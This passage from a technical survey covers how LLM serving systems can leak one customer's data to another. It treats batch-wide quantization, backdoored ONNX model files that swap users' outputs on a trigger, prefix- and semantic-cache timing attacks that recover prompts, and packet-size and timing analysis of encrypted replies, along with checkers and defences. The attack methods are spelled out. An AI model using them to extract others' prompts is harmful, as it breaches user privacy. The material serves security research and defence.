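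Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak. User 1's row then has a range of 1.64 and an α of about 0.0064, whatever user 2 sends. Separate scales are also more accurate, and can be faster on modern GPUs because the processor doesn't have to compare numbers across the whole batch. Most language-model servers already use them for 8-bit integers. Foerster and colleagues found that batch-wide ranges are the default in vLLM's on-the-fly mode for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and in the dynamic quantization functions of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, two general-purpose frameworks. SGLang, another serving engine, offers batch-wide ranges as an option. An operator can close this channel by changing a setting or preparing the model differently.

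### A model file altered on purpose

A supplier of model files can also cause a leak deliberately. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that someone who can edit a model file can add a few operations that do nothing until a request contains a secret trigger. These operations then move data between customers' places in the batch, so the sender of the trigger can receive another customer's answer, replace it, or push the model towards behaviour the sender chooses. In tests of the third attack, the best versions made three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters repeat the other customer's prompt 88% to 100% of the time.

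The attacker cannot choose who shares its batch, so it can more easily collect data from strangers than target a particular person. The alteration is hard to find by inspection or testing. In one model with more than 4,000 operations, the additions for taking and replacing answers came to 19 operations and 8 kilobytes in a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the altered model passes them.

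### Labelling every number

Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker to find such alterations by static taint tracking. It examines files in ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a graph of operations such as matrix products and additions. These graphs have few of the loops and branches that make proofs about general programs difficult, so a checker can follow every path through them.

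The checker first gives each user in the batch a number as a label. For every tensor (a matrix, or a similar table with more dimensions), it creates a shadow tensor of the same shape. Each entry in the shadow is a label showing which users' input might have influenced the corresponding number. User 1's inputs get label 1, user 2's get label 2, and the weights get a neutral label because they come from no user. The checker also records the labels it expects in the output, where user 1's part should carry only label 1.

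It then goes through the graph and applies a rule for each kind of operation:

- An operation on single numbers, such as a sine, leaves the label as it was.
- Adding two tensors combines the labels of each pair of numbers.
- A matrix product combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each sum.
- An operation that only rearranges data rearranges the shadow in the same way.
- Operations that look up or overwrite entries at computed positions need rules of their own, because the positions may depend on someone's data.

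At the end, the checker compares the labels in the output's shadow with the expected ones and flags the file if any entry carries another user's label. It doesn't need to find the trigger in an altered file, because the path from user 2's data to user 1's output is in the graph even if no one activates it.

The obvious way to store the labels is as a complete set for each number. For a batch of 256 users, that takes 256 bits per number, which is far more than the number itself. But the final comparison asks only whether the set contains the expected user and nobody else, and the smallest and largest labels are enough to answer that. If both are 1, the set is {1}. If they differ, at least two users have had an influence. The checker therefore stores a triple of flags, minimum and maximum, and combines two triples like this:

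(*F*₁, *m*₁, *M*₁) ⋆ (*F*₂, *m*₂, *M*₂) = (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂, min(*m*₁, *m*₂), max(*M*₁, *M*₂))

The neutral label is (∅, +∞, −∞), with no flags. Combining it with another triple leaves that triple unchanged, because any label is below +∞ and above −∞. The rule loses some detail, since users 1, 3 and 7 together give the same triple as users 1 and 7, but both sets fail the test anyway. A mixed triple can never become clean again, because combining can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum.

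The flags mark values that come from a random-number operation. Neither weights nor random numbers belong to a user, but the checker can determine which entry a lookup will fetch when the position is a weight, whereas it has to allow for any entry when the position is random.

In the matrix product from earlier, user 1's 0.64 is a sum of two products, each with one of user 1's numbers and one weight. Its triple is

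(∅, 1, 1) ⋆ (∅, +∞, −∞) ⋆ (∅, 1, 1) ⋆ (∅, +∞, −∞) = (∅, 1, 1)

The rest of user 1's row gets the same triple and user 2's row gets (∅, 2, 2), so the product passes. Suppose the next operation is DynamicQuantizeLinear, ONNX's version of the batch-wide quantization described above. Its scale depends on the maximum and minimum of all four numbers, so the scale's triple is

(∅, 1, 1) ⋆ (∅, 1, 1) ⋆ (∅, 2, 2) ⋆ (∅, 2, 2) = (∅, 1, 2)

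Every rounded value uses the scale, so all four carry the label (∅, 1, 2). If these values reach the output, the comparison fails for both users. The labels are the same for both columns of the table because they describe what could influence a value under any input. The checker therefore finds the leak without needing an extreme input like (8.5, 7.5).

### 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 files, about a terabyte of data, from a collection of ONNX models on the public model library Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks between users in a batch and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear and appeared unintentional. Checking even the most complex model took less than 30 minutes on a 32-core machine, and each file needs checking only once, before deployment.

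The remaining 1,050 files received no verdict. A file could drop out because it failed a basic validity check, had tensors whose sizes could not all be determined in advance, did not use batching, or contained an operation for which the checker had no rule. Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. That proportion is a poor estimate for models in general, since Küchler and colleagues selected only 8-bit and 16-bit versions and the leaking operation belongs to 8-bit quantization. For a provider choosing a file, the bigger practical obstacle is that five files in eight received no verdict. An engineer preparing one particular model can supply the missing sizes and write the missing rules, but doing this for a thousand unfamiliar files would be impractical.

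### What the proof assumes

Each proof covers a single set of tensor sizes. An altered file could stay harmless at those sizes and leak at others, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that will run in production. This is awkward with continuous batching, which can change the sizes at every step.

The proof also covers only the graph in the file. A compiler turns the graph into instructions for the processor, and a malicious compiler could insert a leak after the check. The server could put one user's data in another's place, or mishandle the KV cache, which it stores outside the graph between steps. The proof relies on the compiler and server working correctly, and on a request's position in the batch not depending on the contents of any request.

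The checker cannot yet analyse models in engines such as vLLM, which run them as ordinary program code instead of loading an ONNX graph. vLLM also relies on masks to separate requests. A simple rule for matrix products ignores masks, so it could mark every token as mixed. A checker for such an engine would need a rule that recognises when a mask has removed another user's contribution, and a proof that the engine sets the masks correctly.

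The proof also doesn't cover timing, nor does it cover the sizes of inputs and outputs, which Küchler and colleagues treat as public. The sizes matter because they can change the result of an addition.

### When the sum depends on the load

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding each remaining 4 also leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,000 and the second is 8, so the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

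*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the batch determines the order in which a GPU adds numbers. When the GPU has one row of four numbers to add, it splits the row between two of its processors and adds the two halves at the end. With four rows, there is enough work to give each processor complete rows, which it adds from left to right. A customer's numbers can therefore come out slightly different when other customers' requests are in the batch. The differences are tiny, but if one changes a token, every later token builds on the change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave SGLang the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, always selecting the most likely token. With one model, the text changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33.

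Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing load as the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers to identical requests. It does not count this as a leak across the batch, because the result depends on the number of requests and not on their content. Under the stricter standard of noninterference, it is still a leak, although a customer could learn only facts such as how busy the server is. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a prompt repeated 50 times in batches of different sizes produced at most four different outputs. Four possible outputs can carry at most two bits, though other prompts may produce more outputs.

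The direct solution is a batch-invariant kernel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds each row's numbers in the same order whatever the batch. This makes it slower, because no single order is fast for both one row and a thousand. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, that engine's version is still in beta, and an operator has to switch it on.

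If a provider uses these kernels only for customers who ask for them, one customer's request can slow everyone else's in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single such request forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cuts throughput by 56%. The other customers can measure how much more slowly their tokens arrive, so a customer could use the option to send signals to an accomplice in the same batch.

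Two systems from 2026 recover much of the speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result because the engine uses it to choose a kernel and its settings. Their system, Detent, treats this choice as an information-flow problem. It builds a graph of every value involved in the choice and finds the smallest set it can hold constant to remove every path from the batch to the choice. For one attention kernel in a 70-billion-parameter model, the graph has 8,076 values and Detent has to hold three constant. Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

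Detent's guarantee holds for fixed settings. Its operator tunes them to the expected traffic, but if the operator later retunes them to suit actual traffic, the new settings depend on customers' requests. One model has about 1.6 million permitted combinations of settings, so each retuning could reveal up to 21 bits about the traffic, which is very little if it happens once a month.

Detent also assumes that each answer depends mathematically only on its own request, which is the property the Batch Isolation Checker aims to prove. The two methods are complementary, since the checker shows that no operation combines different users' data and Detent stops batch size from affecting the arithmetic. Xin and colleagues warn that FP8 scales computed over the whole batch still let one request affect another's answer, whichever kernels are used. A provider that installed batch-invariant kernels but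 kept such scales might even help an attacker by removing some of the noise that hides the effect of quantization.

Zhao and colleagues kept the fast kernels and fixed the batch size instead. Their system, CoRun, runs prefill for one request at a time and fills every decode batch with dummy tokens up to a fixed size, such as 256. They prove that a request then gets the same tokens whatever else is running, provided the hardware and software stay the same and no operation mixes requests. Throughput is 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The design suits a busy server, because the GPU does as much computation for a dummy token as for a real one. With a single active request, CoRun is slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed size exceeds 64.

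The proof shows that a customer's tokens don't depend on other customers' requests, but it doesn't cover when those tokens arrive. CoRun handles prompts one after another, so everyone behind a long prompt has to wait for it. A customer whose first token is late can therefore infer that someone ahead may have sent a long prompt.

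## Can shared prompt caches reveal another customer's prompt?

If customers share a prefix cache, an early first token can reveal what another customer wrote. An attacker guesses the opening of that customer's prompt, sends it, and checks whether the time to first token (TTFT) is shorter than it would be without cache reuse. A late first token suggests only that somebody ahead in the queue sent a long prompt.

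### Guessing a code digit by digit

Suppose Bob's prompt begins "My door code is 4829", each digit is a separate token, and the engine can reuse his stored results one token at a time. An attacker sends "My door code is 0", then the same words with 1, 2 and so on. The prompt ending in 4 matches one more of Bob's tokens than the others, so its reply starts slightly sooner. The attacker keeps the 4 and tries each possible next digit. Finding all four digits takes at most 40 probes and 22 on average, whereas an attacker who could test only complete codes might need 10,000.

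Caching in blocks removes much of this advantage. With vLLM's 16-token blocks, a probe gets a faster response only when it matches a whole block. If all four digits fall in one block, the attacker again needs up to 10,000 guesses and also has to know the rest of the block. If a block ends after the second digit, the attacker needs at most 100 guesses for each half of the code.

Large blocks make guessing ordinary prose impractical. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) puts the number of possibilities for 16 unknown tokens at about 10⁸³. But many business prompts come from templates, such as "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>", where the attacker knows everything except the fields. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and checking whether someone has asked about one particular account takes a single request, whatever the block size.

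Server load makes the timing difference harder to measure. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that one uncached token adds about 0.45 milliseconds on a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, a delay that changes in queueing can easily hide. They therefore timed each guess alongside a prompt certain to miss the cache. With one comparison per guess, they recognised 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten, they recognised 99% of hits and mistook only 0.3% of misses.

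Repeating a guess is unreliable because the attacker's first probe enters the cache, and the second one hits it even if the guess is wrong. The attacker can flush the cache between probes by sending unrelated text. With SGLang's default settings, 15 requests of about 200 tokens each were enough, and took about five seconds. But flushing also evicts the victim's entry. If the target is the standing instructions of a company's chatbot, the attacker can put them back in the cache by asking the chatbot another question. A stranger's one-off message, such as Bob's door code, is much harder to steal because it stays out of the cache until Bob sends it again.

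### Attacks on test servers

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their timing. It targets a scheduling policy in SGLang that first serves the waiting request whose opening has the longest match in the cache. If the attacker submits many guesses together, the scheduler moves the correct one forward in the queue.

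Tests of PromptPeek used simulated users and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on an A100 GPU. The average success rate was 99%, including partial recoveries, when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input. It was 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

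Song and colleagues used timing to steal system prompts from a chatbot that ran on SGLang in a local network. They trained a language model on similar prompts to propose likely next tokens, so the attack needed an average of only 5.6 guesses per recovered token. Testing each guess took 20 requests, ten for the guess and ten for a comparison prompt, so recovering a token took about 111 requests.

The 89% success rate is for individual tokens, and the attack seldom got far into a prompt. In the best 100 of 200 prompts, it recovered about 12 tokens on average and 81 at most. It gave up on a prompt after 80 wrong guesses at the same position. The model that proposed the guesses limited the attack, so an attacker with a better model should get further.

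InputSnatch, an attack that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, fills in the fields of known templates and works even with vLLM's larger blocks. Addagada reports that, under realistic limits on time and requests, it succeeds 62% of the time for disease names and 13.5% for symptom descriptions. An attacker can work through a list of diseases, but people describe symptoms in many different ways.

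### An audit of 17 providers

These attacks work only if the server shares its cache between customers. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for such sharing in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which almost certainly nobody else had sent. A second account, in a different organisation where the provider had organisations, then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for fresh random prompts. They counted a service as sharing only if, without sharing, chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

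Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one model's cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat models' caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

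A customer of any of the seven services could in principle have checked whether someone had sent a particular long document. The digit-by-digit attack was not feasible, because Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token. The signal also weakened for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. For the two embedding models, the first account had to send its prompt 25 times before the second could detect it, perhaps because the provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

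The audit's cache hits also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model is decoder-only, which the company had not disclosed. A prompt can reuse the stored results for the beginning of another prompt only if each token's results do not depend on later tokens. This is true of decoder-only models but not of many embedding models. A customer can test for these hits with two of its own prompts, so keeping customers' caches separate does not prevent this leak.

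Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding model.

Providers now share caches only within an account, which doesn't protect users of the same account from each other. Song and colleagues built a document-summarising application that sent every user's files through one DeepSeek account, which is common practice. They prepared 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a simulated victim upload half of them, and then uploaded all 200 as an ordinary user. They took a reply that started within two seconds as a sign that the document was already cached. This identified 89% of the victim's documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. At a law firm, just knowing that someone uploaded a certain contract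 could reveal a merger. According to Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, a later study, *KeyPooling*, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that deliberately pooled them.

### A separate cache for each customer

A cache entry computed from Bob's prompt should carry the label {Bob: Bob}, and another customer's hit on that entry counts as an information flow from Bob to that customer. The strictest policy allows only Bob's requests to use the entry.

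A provider can enforce this policy by keeping a separate index for each customer, called a partition, or by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the hashes that identify blocks. Writing H for the hash function,

*h*₀ = H(salt, block 0)

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

Because the hashes form a chain, the salt changes all of them. Two customers who send identical text get different hashes, so neither can hit the other's cache entries. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request. KVGov, the system Addagada proposed in August 2026, computes the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret key on the server, so customers can't work out each other's salts. This takes about 1.3 microseconds more than an ordinary hash.

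Salts rule out hits between customers as long as nobody can make two different inputs produce the same hash. Addagada also reports simulated attacks that always succeed without salts and never succeed with them, but the simulation assumes both results, so the evidence that salts work is the hash function's resistance to collisions. A smaller leak remains because salted entries still compete for the same memory. If Bob sends a lot of text, the engine may evict another customer's older entries, and that customer can notice that a prompt they often repeat has slowed down. This can reveal how busy other customers are, but not what they wrote.

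The main drawback of separate caches is that users can no longer reuse each other's cached prompts, and estimates of the effect vary. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. But *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts. In their tests, separating users raised TTFT by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang measured a 44% to 46% increase in median TTFT on a 14-billion-parameter model.

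The amount of repeated computation also depends on whether the provider separates caches by account or by individual user. When all of an application's users share one account's cache, they can reuse the cached results for its system prompt, but the cache can still leak one user's prompts to another. With a separate cache for each user, the engine has to process the system prompt again for each of them.

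As a compromise, Addagada suggests adding the salt at the first block where customers' prompts differ instead of at the start. Customers would then share the cache for the standing instructions, and the salt would protect everything after them. On an A100 with a 7-billion-parameter model, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds for a 2,119-token prompt without a cached opening and 32.8 milliseconds with one. If the first 2,000 tokens were shared and the rest private, the estimated delay would be 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps about 93% of the saving. Nobody has measured this, because current engines accept a salt only at the start.

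This policy treats the shared opening as public. If the opening consists of a company's valuable instructions and the provider shares it between accounts, an outsider can still guess at them. Someone also has to set the boundary correctly for each application, because any secret before it is unprotected.

An application's developer can get a similar effect by starting each prompt with a different identifier for each user. Matching starts at the first token, so this prevents nearly all sharing between users. The application has to add the identifier itself and keep it hard to guess, or an attacker could put another user's identifier in front of guesses at that user's prompt.

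### Sharing what looks harmless

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, uses a classifier to decide which cache entries customers may share. SafeKV marks every new entry as private to its creator. The classifier then checks the text in the background, and if it finds nothing sensitive, SafeKV makes the entry available to everyone. Making the entry available is declassification, and the classifier has the authority to remove Bob's policy.

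The check has three stages. Pattern rules look for text such as email addresses, and a small language model then classifies what the rules don't flag. If the small model's confidence is low, SafeKV sends the text and the recent conversation to the large model that serves customers. On multilingual tests, the rules alone were 37% to 39% accurate and the small model about 97%. On longer prompts, where only the context makes something sensitive, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, while DeepSeek-R1, a strong large model, stayed above 90%.

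Chu and colleagues calculate the chance that a sensitive entry becomes shareable by multiplying the three stages' miss rates. If these were 60%, 3% and 10%, the chance would be 0.18%. But the large model checks only the entries that the small model classifies with low confidence. If the small model made all its mistakes with high confidence, the large model would catch none of them and the chance would be 1.8%. The classifier is also designed mainly to find personal data, so it could mark a company's secret instructions as shareable unless the operator adds rules for them.

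SafeKV can also make an entry private again if requests for it look like guessing. It judges this by the number of different users divided by the number of hits. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger as a sudden rise in this ratio in one part of the paper and as a low value in another. The conflict matters because an attacker who uses one account lowers the ratio, while one who uses many raises it. Once the safeguard reacted in their test, the attacker could only guess. Until then, the attacker could observe hits, and a single hit can be enough to confirm a guess.

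In more than 94% of the periods tested, on average, the attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses. SafeKV also recovers much of the speed lost by keeping caches separate. In multi-turn conversations on a 235-billion-parameter model, separate caches increased the time to first token by 50% compared with full sharing, while SafeKV increased it by 12%. On DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118% with separate caches and 34% with SafeKV.

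### Making a hit look like a miss

A provider could also let customers share entries but delay every hit so that it takes as long as a miss. Gu and colleagues point out that customers would lose the faster replies, while the provider would still save GPU time. Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, adds the delay only when someone appears to be guessing another customer's prompt.

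An attacker who is guessing has to send many different continuations of the same opening, such as "My door code is" followed by 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each customer and each opening, Mirage keeps a score that it updates with every request:

new score = 0.995^*t* × old score + *w* · *n*

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the last request, and *n* is 1 if the continuation is new and 0 if it is a repeat. The weight *w* is 1 for openings the provider considers sensitive and 0 for public ones. By default, delays begin when the score exceeds 1. The first new continuation brings the score to exactly 1, so Mirage does not delay its reply. If a second one follows ten seconds later, the score becomes 0.95 + 1 = 1.95, and Mirage starts delaying replies to prompts with that opening.

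The delay has to apply to every token in the stream. Suppose a hit would deliver its first three tokens after 150, 180 and 210 milliseconds, and a slow miss would deliver its first after 420. Mirage adds 270 milliseconds to each of the hit's tokens, so they arrive at 420, 450 and 480. If it held back only the first token, all three would arrive together at 420, and the burst would reveal the hit. Mirage sets the target near the slow end of recent misses, with a safety margin, and adjusts it for prompt length and server load. It also shuffles the replies to guesses that arrive together, which hides the order that PromptPeek relies on.

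Yan and Zhang ran three attacks on models of 1.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One of them, OptiLeak, uses the order of replies, as PromptPeek does. The table shows the range of success rates across the models, with up to 10,000 guesses per target. The last column is from a separate speed test on the 8-billion-parameter model, in which 64 customers shared one sensitive opening on a server close to its capacity.

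| Defence | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak | TTFT on a busy server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2–92.4% | 0–59.4% | 67.6–81.8% | 542 ms |
| Partitions | 0.5–1.0% | 0% | 0% | 1,858 ms |
| Salts | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| SafeKV | 0.5–2.0% | 0% | 0% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0–0.2% | 0–0.4% | 0% | 611 ms |

All four defences bring the attacks close to the success rate of random guessing, even though the server handled one request at a time and cached single tokens, which favours the attacker. The defences differ much more in speed. SafeKV is nearly as slow as partitions in the last column because it gives each customer a private copy of anything sensitive. Mirage lets the GPU reuse one copy and delays only the delivery. For public prompts, its median TTFT stayed within 1.5% of the undefended server's.

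Mirage's biggest weakness is that it does not delay the first guess. One guess is unlikely to reveal a door code, but it is enough to check whether someone has asked about a particular account. A provider can set the allowance to zero, but then Mirage also delays an honest customer's first request with a sensitive opening. In Yan and Zhang's test, this raised that request's TTFT from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

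Separate scores also give each verified account one guess without penalty, so an attacker with 40 accounts could in principle make all 40 probes for the door code. Mirage gives anonymous users one common score to prevent this. When Yan and Zhang applied a common score to everyone, it delayed 93% of honest requests that continued the same opening in different ways. These took 87 milliseconds instead of 25, about as long as with separate caches.

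An attacker can wait several minutes between guesses for the score to fade. In a test that kept the victim's entry in the cache throughout and reset the score before each guess, this attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider these conditions unrealistic, because other customers' requests would normally push the entry out of the cache during the wait. Their argument is good for Bob's door code but weaker for a popular chatbot's instructions, because users' constant requests include those instructions and keep them in the cache.

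The delayed replies still leak a little. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier to tell delayed hits from real misses, using 20 timings of each prompt. Given one hit and one miss, it would identify the hit 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculate that this leaks at most 0.06 bits per probe. A four-digit code holds 13.3 bits, so even if the first, undelayed probe reveals one full bit, the attacker needs at least about 200 delayed probes to learn the rest. A classifier that used the gaps between tokens did better on the 14-billion-parameter model, reaching 63%. The same calculation then gives 0.26 bits per probe, which lowers the minimum to about 50 probes. A better classifier than the ones Yan and Zhang tried could extract more.

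### Caches that match by meaning

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. For example, "recommend a comedy movie" can return the answer stored for "give me suggestions for a comedy movie", so an attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words to get a hit. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, which makes the timing difference far easier to detect than with a prefix cache.

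Song and colleagues attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, to find out whether a user had asked about a named person with a particular medical condition. One probe detected 81.4% of such requests, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. With five probes, the attack also wrongly flagged 15% of requests that named the same person with a different condition.

Salts don't help here, because the cache compares prompts by meaning rather than by hash. A provider can instead give each customer a separate index to search. Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to count how many different subjects a customer asks about in quick succession. Without a defence, an attacker correctly picked the victim's topic from 40 options in 54% to 62% of trials. The adapted Mirage reduced this to between 1% and 3%, about the same as guessing.

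Delaying replies cannot hide the answer itself, however. A cache hit gives one customer text that the model wrote for another, and that text may repeat details from the original question. Song and colleagues propose replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders before the cache compares or stores anything, then restoring each user's own details in the reply. This added about 6 milliseconds to a hit that took 140. They tested only the speed, so it is unclear how many private details the detection software would miss.

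## What do the size and timing of encrypted replies give away?

Unlike an attacker probing a cache, someone watching the network doesn't have to send any requests. An internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can record every packet of Bob's encrypted conversation with a chatbot. They can't read the conversation, but they can see how large each packet is and when it passes.

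Ordinary web encryption, called TLS, hides neither. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation between a message's size before and after encryption, where *C* is a small constant:

size(encrypted) = size(original) + *C*

TLS doesn't disguise timing either, because the server encrypts and sends each message as soon as it is ready. When a reply is streamed, the observer can get a size and a delay for every token, instead of the one size and one delay that a reply sent in one piece would reveal.

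The sentence "I have an itchy rash." has tokens of 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1 characters, counting the space before each word. If every packet also carries 100 bytes of fixed data, the packets measure 101, 105, 103, 106, 105 and 101 bytes, and the observer subtracts 100 from each to recover the token lengths. Some services resend the whole reply so far with each new token, so the observer subtracts the size of the previous message instead.

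### From lengths to sentences

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) reports this leak in 11 of 16 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Lengths alone leave many possibilities. If a sentence has an unknown four-letter noun and an unknown five-letter noun, nearly 800,000 pairs fit. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to translate lists of lengths into English, using a large collection of GPT-4's replies so that it would learn GPT-4's habitual phrases. A second model reconstructed each later sentence using the guess at the previous one.

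On 10,000 test replies, the attack got the topic of the first sentence right 54.5% of the time and came very close to its meaning 28.9% of the time. For whole replies, the rates were 38% and 5.5%. The test for a correct topic was lenient. For a reply about how certain foods help with mental focus and productivity, it accepted a guess about weight loss and inflammation. On traffic from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the success rate for first sentences fell to 17.7%.

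### Gaps between tokens

Timing also reveals information because some methods for speeding up a model save more work on easy text than on hard text. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and supplies the next one itself. Tokens therefore arrive in quick groups when the text is predictable and closer to one at a time when it is difficult.

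Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tried to tell medical conversations from programming ones when both were equally likely. On open models, they were right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time using only the timing of several exchanges. On ChatGPT's website, they were right 79% to 82% of the time after a single reply, using packet sizes as well as timing. They also identified which of ten languages a conversation was in about 49% of the time. These attacks can stop working over time. One trained on GPT-3.5's timing fell to chance accuracy after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

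An attacker who can add text to Bob's prompt, such as the maker of a malicious application, can learn more. For example, if the prompt contains a secret number, the attacker can append an awkwardly worded question about whether its first digit is 7. In Carlini and Nasr's test, the draft model always answered no, while the large model was usually right. The large model therefore accepted the draft when the digit was not 7 and rejected it when the digit was 7, which delayed the second token. This delay gave the attacker the right answer 97.2% of the time without access to the reply.

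Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern more reliably. If the server sends all the tokens from one pass together, a larger packet means that the large model accepted more of the draft. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this to work out which of 50 medical questions a user had asked a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away. Sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time and timing 14.4%, compared with 2% for guessing. The attacker had trained on the same 50 questions. When the researchers set the model to vary its wording more, the success rate using sizes fell to 24%. In tests of three other speculation methods with reworded questions, the highest success rates were 19% to 40%.

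A customer can use this signal to extract the provider's data. One method, REST, drafts tokens by looking up similar text in a stored collection, so any tokens it drafts correctly must be in that collection. By watching which tokens arrived together, Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. Filling the collection with customers' conversations creates a new way for data to leak from one customer to another, which a provider can avoid by using only public text.

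The length of the whole reply can also give away information. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, cited by McDonald and Bar Or, found in 2024 that the number of tokens can depend on the language of a translation or on the category that a model assigns to a text. An observer can estimate this number from the total response time, even if padding hides the length of every token. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that Mirage, the defence against cache timing, does not prevent this leak.

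### Looking for a rare topic

In most of these attacks, the attacker chooses among a few equally likely answers. A government searching for people who discuss a forbidden subject has a harder task, because nearly all the traffic is about something else. McDonald and Bar Or studied this problem with 28 commercial models. They worded a question about whether money laundering is legal in 100 ways and sent each wording about 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers using 80 of the wordings and tested whether they could recognise replies to the other 20.

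Recall is the share of conversations on the target topic that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on that topic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, and report 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for the same 17 models.

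That projection goes far beyond the test. The published figures fit a test set with about 2,340 unrelated conversations and 2,000 on the target topic, a ratio close to one to one. If *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × *f*)

One false alarm in 2,340 makes *f* about 0.043%, which produces 4.3 false alarms for every target conversation. At 50% recall, precision is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10%, close to the 10.5% that McDonald and Bar Or report for several models. A precision of 100% means there were no false alarms among the 2,340, but by the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At 20% recall, precision could then be as low as 1.5%.

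Even that rate would be useful for surveillance, because it is 150 times the rate in the traffic as a whole, and an observer can watch the same person again to see whether the alarm repeats. A single alarm would be poor evidence against anyone.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models that they hosted themselves. From the replies alone, they identified which of six kinds of task a new prompt belonged to 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The six kinds were equally common in this test. If a typical kind made up only one conversation in 1,000, about 1% of the conversations flagged as that kind would be flagged correctly. They also used the traffic to identify which of the ten models was answering, with more than 95% accuracy. When several AI agents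 worked on a task together, they could identify which of ten kinds of task it was from one agent's traffic 66.5% to 78% of the time.

### Padding and bundling

A provider can add random bytes to each packet, make all packets the same size, wait and send several tokens together, or mix in dummy packets. The table shows each remedy's overhead and what still leaked afterwards. The third column gives the share of 50 medical questions that Wei and colleagues identified with three speculation methods, and the fourth gives McDonald and Bar Or's averaged score for GPT-4o mini.

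| Remedy | Cost | Medical questions | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49–100% | 97.5–98.2% |
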